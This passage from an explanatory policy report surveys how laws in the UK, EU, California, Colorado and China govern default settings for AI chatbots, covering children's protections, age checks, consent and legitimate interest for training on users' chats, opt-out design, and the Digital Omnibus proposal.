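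The code lets a company either establish users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risks or apply the standards to everyone. Applying them to everyone works well for privacy settings. For example, adults lose little if location tracking is off by default, because they can turn it on.

#### The EU guidelines

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to meet this requirement. Under these guidelines, minors' accounts should be private by default, with features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and push notifications, turned off. AI chatbots built into a platform should not activate automatically for minors, and the platform should not encourage minors to use them.

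The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark for compliance, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025). They apply to online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, so they would cover an assistant inside Instagram but generally not a standalone chatbot. A 14-year-old could therefore be better protected from an assistant that appears in a social network without the user asking for it than from a standalone chatbot.

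The DSA does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, but the Commission's guidelines recommend age checks for some services. The Commission issued a prototype age-verification app alongside the guidelines.

#### California and other states

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows, the law gives operators a reason to avoid learning which users are minors.

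SB 1119 replaces those provisions and removes that incentive. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine each user's age or protect everyone as if they were children. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and most duties begin that July. The bill defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so it probably covers some general assistants that remember past conversations. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants and customer service bots.

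Only a parent may change certain settings, including limits on notifications, time and memory between conversations. *SB 1119* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses a June draft that set the time limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Operators must also assess risks before release and submit to independent audits.

The rule on memory reverses ChatGPT's earlier default, which left memory on unless parents turned it off. If one family in ten uses the controls, at least 90 per cent of teenagers would have memory under the old default and at most 10 per cent under the new one. Some will lose a useful study aid because their parents never open the settings. That loss seems acceptable because memory also makes a chatbot feel like a confidant.

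Applying the protections for minors to every user is less realistic here than under the British code, because adults would face time limits designed for children and have no parent to lift them. Most large providers will presumably check ages instead. Some may exclude minors, since operators that do so only have to meet the age-check duties. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, backed the law in a letter to Newsom and praised "protections that apply automatically to teen users". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the June draft as too prescriptive.

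Colorado's 2026 law requires any public conversational AI service to estimate users' ages, and the state's attorney general published draft rules in August. New York's earlier law on companion chatbots requires crisis protocols and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as the first such law with protections tailored to minors.

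### Objections to age checks

Critics of age checks say that children get round them and that they reduce adults' privacy. Nearly half of British children say the checks are easy to bypass, and a third have done so, some by drawing on fake moustaches, according to *Instagram Instants, Age Verification Doesn't Work, and More 3-Year-Olds Have iPads* (Paredes, 2026), a newsletter from a company that sells monitoring software to parents.

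Age estimates also misclassify some adults as minors. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, and its software recognises 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. The teen mode would then apply to 90 minors and 45 adults. With 1.2 billion users and the same proportions, it would apply to about 54 million adults, each of whom might have to submit a selfie or an identity document to leave it. A company should delete that evidence as soon as it has checked the user's age.

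Estimating a user's age does not always protect privacy better than verifying it. 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes the European Commission's warning that less accurate methods may process more personal data. Software that infers age from months of conversations is an example. Cryptographic proofs, by contrast, can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else.

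California will rely mainly on an age signal from the phone. Operating systems will have to ask for an age when someone sets up an account and tell apps which of four brackets the user falls into: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This spares each app from collecting documents, but the signal will be wrong if the age entered at set-up is wrong. It will work best where a parent sets up the child's phone, and worst for shared computers and for chatbots opened in a browser, where the state's proposed rules accept facial analysis or identity documents but not a user's own statement of their age.

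Some evasion is tolerable if the protections are mild and automatic, because most children won't bother to avoid them. The stricter the teen mode, the more teenagers will try to leave it, and those who succeed lose all its protections. Providers should therefore keep the most important safeguards, such as the response to a suicidal user, the same for all ages.

### Free speech and teenagers' privacy

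American courts protect the right of minors, as well as adults, to receive information. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because its broad restrictions might have effectively banned minors from using chatbots, according to his veto message in California Legislature records. Age checks can also deter adults who want to ask a sensitive question anonymously.

A default about how a product works arguably restricts speech less than a ban on what it may say. A federal appeals court drew a similar line in September 2025 in a case over California's 2024 law on social media feeds. It let the state require a private mode by default for minors but blocked a default that would have hidden like counts. By that reasoning, time limits and memory settings should be easier to defend than SB 1119's liability for excessive flattery, which depends on the chatbot's words. Courts have not settled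 whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were.

Teenagers also need privacy from their parents. A teenager who asks about their sexuality, or about violence at home, could be harmed if an alert reached the wrong adult. Alerts might also stop teenagers from seeking help, including those they are meant to protect.

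SB 1119 partly allows for this. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may give the child direct access to a crisis line instead of notifying a linked parent. The June draft would also have required operators to tell teenagers with linked accounts that a parent might receive an alert. Teenagers may accept narrow alerts more readily than general surveillance. A Google-branded survey by Kantar found them most open to tools with a clear benefit, such as emergency alerts and the detection of bullying. A sensible default would be to tell the teenager what triggers an alert, report the danger without sharing the conversation, and let them name another trusted adult if a parent is the problem.

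## Checking a default against the law

Some laws and codes state whether a setting must be on or off by default for children. Few do this for adults, so an auditor usually must judge a default by more general rules. The result depends on where the user lives, what the setting controls, and which legal ground the company claims for using the data.

The GDPR, which Britain has kept in its own version, allows a company to use personal data only on one of six grounds. The company must tell people which ground it relies on, so its privacy notice should name it. A provider can usually store a chat so that the user can return to it, because that is part of the service the user asked for. Training on the chat needs its own ground, which in practice is either the user's consent or the company's legitimate interest. Consent requires an opt-in or an active choice, while legitimate interest permits an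 opt-out if the company's interest outweighs the person's.

### Does the setting require consent?

EU law sometimes leaves a company little choice but to ask for consent. Under the rule behind cookie banners, an app needs consent to read or store information on someone's device unless this is necessary to provide a service they asked for. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms need consent to combine personal data from separate services. Using data about health, religion or sexual orientation usually requires explicit consent, because the GDPR bans processing such data and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions.

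The ban is hard for chatbot providers to comply with. Someone who tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their antidepressants has disclosed health data, and no filter will catch every such message. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set. On a strict reading, a provider could not train on unfiltered chats without explicit consent.

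Where the law requires consent, a preselected box does not provide it. The CJEU settled this in *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online prize draw in Germany. Entrants saw two boxes. The first was empty, and they had to tick it to take part, which allowed sponsors to contact them. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising, though they could untick it and still enter.

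The court reasoned that a box left ticked doesn't show whether the person agreed, overlooked it or never read the text beside it. Pressing the button to enter the draw also didn't count as agreeing to the cookies, because consent has to relate specifically to the use in question. The company also had to tell people how long the cookies would last and whether other companies could read them.

An AI provider therefore cannot treat pressing "Continue" at sign-up as consent to training, or treat a switch that is on by default as consent that the user is free to withdraw. If a provider says it relies on consent but the switch was already on when the account opened, the auditor needs no further evidence of a violation.

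*Planet49* left open whether a company may make consent to advertising a condition of entering a lottery, because the German court had not asked. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a company could be challenged if it denied its chatbot to everyone who refused to let it train on their data.

#### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR applies even when a company does not need consent. By default, the company may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Romania's data protection authority, the ANSPDCP, says default settings include both those the user can change and those only the company can change. Offering a switch is therefore not enough to comply. In a summary of Article 25, the EDPB (2026) adds that a system holding health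 data needs much stronger measures than one holding public business contacts.

The rule is clearest on who can see personal data. A company may not make someone's data accessible to an unlimited number of people unless that person takes some action to allow it. A provider would find it hard to defend letting search engines index shared chats by default. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly because children's accounts were public by default.

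Training is a harder case, because what is "necessary" depends on the purpose. Answering a user's question doesn't require training on it, but a company can list "improving our models" as a separate purpose and argue that it needs chats for that. The better reading is that the company must also show why it needs so many chats, in such detail, for so long. Otherwise, it could justify almost any default by adding a line to its privacy policy. A provider with a billion users would struggle to explain why a small sample would not be enough. Still, there seems to be no ruling that Article 25 alone requires training to be off by default.

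### If the company relies on legitimate interest, can people really object?

To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a specific and lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that users' interests do not outweigh its own. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that AI development can meet these conditions, depending on the case. It listed measures that count in a company's favour, such as leaving time between announcing the training and starting it, and letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason.

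The Court of Justice has been more sceptical. In the 2023 Meta case, it doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of users who did not expect such extensive use of their data. That case concerned tracking people across other websites and apps, so it does not settle the question for chats, although a switch named "Improve the model for everyone" describes a similar purpose.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object to certain uses of their personal data. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds. For other uses based on legitimate interest, the person has to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons. The company must also draw people's attention to this right, clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. A setting for opting out of AI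 training may fail this requirement if people can discover it only by exploring the settings, even if it works.

Regulators and campaigners have challenged several companies that train on users' data by default.

| Dispute | Demand | What the company changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Ireland, 2024–25 | The regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts | Clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to object | Training began in May 2025, with an opt-out |
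| Meta, Germany, 2025 | A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the same training | Nothing further | The court refused an injunction |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | The regulator ordered Meta to stop, on pain of a daily fine of R$50,000 | Notices by email and in the app, a simpler form, a 30-day wait and no use of minors' data | The regulator lifted the ban after two months |
| X, Ireland, 2024–25 | The regulator asked the High Court to stop X training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' posts | X agreed not to use posts collected from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | X made the promise permanent; the regulator opened an inquiry in April 2025 |
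| LinkedIn, UK, 2024–25 | The regulator questioned training that was on by default | LinkedIn suspended it, then gave advance notice | Training began in November 2025, still on by default |

None of these disputes led to an opt-in. In four of the five, the company went on to train on people's data unless they objected. Regulators did obtain better notice, more time and a simpler way to refuse. Those gains are worth having because many people who would object never learn that they can. Meta's original form had asked people to explain how the training affected them, which must have discouraged some of them from objecting.

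The timing of an opt-out can matter as much as its design. The Irish court heard that X started using posts on 7 May 2024 but did not offer an opt-out until 16 July. For those ten weeks, users had a right to object but no opt-out with which to exercise it. An auditor should compare the date when a company started using the data with the date when people could first refuse.

The Cologne ruling is the most favourable to AI companies. The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive way to pursue it, and that users could object or make their posts private. But this was a preliminary decision in urgent proceedings, and it mainly concerned posts that anyone could already read. The reasoning is much less convincing for private chats, which people do not expect to be public and often contain more sensitive information.

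An auditor can check whether the right to object works in practice by submitting an objection from a test account. The company should not demand a reason and then use it to refuse the objection, and the confirmation should state which data the objection covers. The auditor should also look for a form that people without an account can use, since their friends and relatives may have described them in posts or chats.

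### Is refusing as easy as accepting?

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. This requirement doesn't apply when a company relies on legitimate interest, because the user never gave consent. Other rules address the design of the choice more directly.

#### California's symmetry rule

California's privacy regulations require "symmetry in choice", which means the path to the more private option must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the less private one. Violations listed in the regulations include offering only "Yes" and "Ask me later", or putting "Accept All" next to a button that only leads to more settings. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because refusing advertising cookies on its website took two steps and allowing them took one.

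The symmetry rule covers requests and consent under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which limits its value for AI training. King and colleagues list the six rights the act gives consumers: to find out what a company has collected, correct it, delete it, stop its sale or sharing, limit the use of sensitive information, and receive equal treatment when they use these rights. The list doesn't include a general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats, so a chatbot's training switch may fall outside the rule.

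Even where California's rule applies, it does not determine whether a setting starts on or off. The rule compares the steps needed to opt out with the steps needed to opt back in. An ordinary switch passes because it takes the same number of clicks in both directions, even though someone who keeps the default never has to click anything.

#### The EU's ban on dark patterns

The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions making one option more prominent, asking again after someone has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, misled people about whether X had verified an account.

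This ban also adds less than its wording suggests. It excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's law on unfair commercial practices already covers. A training opt-out concerns personal data, so the GDPR will usually apply instead. Standalone chatbots are also generally not online platforms, so the ban generally doesn't cover them. It is more likely to matter when a social network repeatedly urges people to turn on its built-in assistant.

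#### China's limit of four clicks

China has taken a more concrete approach. In a February 2024 technical document, the country's cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI services to give users a convenient way to stop what they type from being used for training. If the control is a menu option, users should be able to reach it within four clicks of the main screen. Providers must also make clear whether they are collecting this data and how to turn the collection off. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and reportedly keeps the four-click limit.

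The standard gives four clicks as an example of what counts as convenient, and that count covers only reaching the control. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it carries more weight than that suggests because providers must pass a security assessment before offering many public AI services in China.

ChatGPT is not available in China, but its training switch would just meet the Chinese limit of four clicks. Reaching the switch on the web takes four clicks, and the two more needed to turn it off and confirm don't count towards the limit.

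An auditor can check a limit on clicks in a minute, whereas a regulator may take years to judge whether a design "materially impairs" a decision. But a control four clicks away doesn't help users who don't know it exists, and a provider could meet the limit while labeling the control confusingly. The Chinese rule also lets the company train until the user objects. A stronger rule would also require the company to notify every user before training begins.

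### Must the product arrive in a safe configuration?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates some defaults regardless of whether users consent or object. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as smart speakers and phone apps. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products with a secure default configuration and let users reset them to their original state. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

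The act also requires automatic security updates, where suitable for a product, to be on by default, with a clear and easy way to turn them off. The reasons for a protective default are unusually strong here because few people want to evaluate each update, almost everyone benefits from a repaired flaw, and one person's infected device can be used to attack others. The opt-out remains for people whose equipment an update might disrupt.

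For an AI agent, a secure configuration could mean that the app starts with its sandbox on and cannot run commands unchecked. The act doesn't mention agents' permission settings, so manufacturers will have to work out what it requires from their own risk assessments and technical standards. The act generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but it can cover the servers behind an app if the app cannot work without them.

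Security is also different from privacy. A smart speaker could protect its recordings from criminals and still send them to the manufacturer for training. The Cyber Resilience Act limits products to data necessary for their intended purpose, but this raises the same argument about purposes as Article 25 of the GDPR. Complying with the act therefore does not prove that a training default is lawful.

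Britain already has a narrower rule. Since April 2024, manufacturers of connected consumer products may not ship every unit with the same default password. An auditor can easily check compliance with such a specific ban, but it doesn't address other ways a product can be insecure.

### The EU's plan to write AI training into the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus would directly address the legal ground for AI training. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 and estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that delays duties under the EU's AI Act became law in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

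The Commission's draft contained a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. An explanatory note from the Council of the EU describes the draft's safeguards, which include more transparency and an "unconditional right to object". A user could have objected without giving reasons, and the company could not have refused the objection.

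#### How the member states changed their position

Member states at first resisted Article 88c. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) compiled in March, Latvia warned that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text explicitly opposed Article 88c.

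Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and put the clause back, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). Germany and other large states informally supported the idea. Critics pointed out that Google, Meta and many other technology companies run their European operations from Ireland, and that two companies paid almost 40 per cent of the country's corporate tax in 2024. The presidency said it aimed to reduce administrative burdens while "fully upholding data privacy".

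Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the Council agreed in October. Germany objected partly to weak protection for trade secrets, according to Cornelißen, and it had pressed for further cuts to data protection rules, so its vote doesn't mean that it opposed easier AI training.

#### What the Council's text would change

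Under the clause, now called Article 88bis, companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The clause also refers to safeguards and to the right to object under Article 21. Cornelißen says these would apply to AI processing on any legal ground.

This right to object is weaker than the one the Commission proposed. Under Article 21, people must give grounds relating to their own situation, and a company with compelling reasons can refuse. Reports that the Council "kept" the right to object are accurate but can hide this difference. A provider could still honour every objection voluntarily, as Meta said it would in Europe. Users would benefit most if Parliament restored the word "unconditional".

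Health and other sensitive data would get a narrower exception. Training data could include them only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. If it could not, it would have to keep them out of the model's answers and away from other companies. It is unclear how this would apply to chatbots. A provider knows that many people will ask about their health, so it is hard to call the health data in those conversations incidental.

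A separate clause covers pseudonymised data, in which names and other direct identifiers have been replaced. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient that could not identify the people concerned, so a company that bought pseudonymised chats might have no duty to handle objections about them. It would then be important to test whether the recipient can identify anyone, because a language model can infer so much from ordinary text.

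#### The arguments for and against

Supporters want legal certainty because providers already rely on legitimate interest for training, and a regulator or court could reject that basis after they have spent heavily on a model. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both the clause on legitimate interest and an exception for incidental sensitive data. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the package would cut compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

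The privacy group noyb calls the clause a "digital expropriation". According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the clause would automatically make AI companies' use of personal data lawful, even for posts written decades ago and people who have never used an AI product. The group says the safeguards add nothing because they repeat duties that already apply. It also expects American companies to benefit most, since they hold far more data about Europeans than European companies do.

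Much of this dispute is about whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against the user's. Cornelißen says it would, because the clause refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which includes that test. Noyb reads the clause as assuming that the test favours the company. The change would be modest and mostly confirm current practice if Cornelißen is right, but people would lose one of their main protections if noyb is. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating in the clause that the test still applies in each case.

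The competitiveness argument also depends on the type of data. A small European developer that trains on public web pages cannot ask everyone named on them for consent, so legitimate interest may be the only practical ground. But a chatbot provider can ask its users the next time they log in. The case for relying on legitimate interest is therefore much weaker for chats than for web pages, yet the Council's clause treats them alike. Spain suggested a different limit, which would require companies to justify any use of real personal data and to anonymise that data, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

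#### What happens next

Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission can't start until then. One of its two lead negotiators, Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda", while the other, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, says she accepts no compromises on data protection. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

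An earlier draft from Parliament's committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In November, a broad coalition appealed to lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement on the website of the French Human Rights League (LDH).

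Until the institutions agree, the current GDPR applies in full. A company that stopped weighing users' interests now, or made it harder for users to object because it expected the new clause to pass, would be breaking the law.

### Requirements by setting

The table brings together the main rules as they stood in early December 2026, including some that earlier sections describe in more detail.

| Setting | Jurisdiction | Requirement | Type of rule | Status |
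|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies a site does not strictly need | EU | Consent, with no preselected box | Binding law and court ruling | In force |
| Any setting that affects personal data | EU and UK | Only necessary data by default | Binding law | In force |
| Training based on legitimate interest | EU and UK | A balancing test and a right to object | Binding law | In force |
| Training under the Digital Omnibus | EU | Express permission to rely on legitimate interest, with a right to object | Proposed law | Parliament's position due February 2027 |
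| Training on what users type | China | An off switch within four clicks | Recommended standard | In effect since November 2025 |
| Sale or sharing of data | California | Opting out no harder than opting in; companies must honour GPC | Binding law and regulations | In force |
| Preference signal in browsers | California | Browsers must include the setting | Binding law | From 2027 |
| Design of online platforms | EU | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Binding law | In force, with exceptions |
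| Security of apps and devices | EU | Secure configuration; suitable automatic updates on | Binding law | Main duties from December 2027 |
| Financial agents' permissions | UK | Clear limits that protect consumers | Regulator's expectations | Published November 2026 |
| Privacy settings for under-18s | UK | High privacy by default | Statutory code | Applied since September 2021 |
| Minors' accounts on platforms | EU | Private by default; built-in chatbots not activated automatically | Guidelines | Published July 2025 |
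| Children's use of companion chatbots | California | Protective settings that only a parent can change | Binding law | Most duties from July 2027 |
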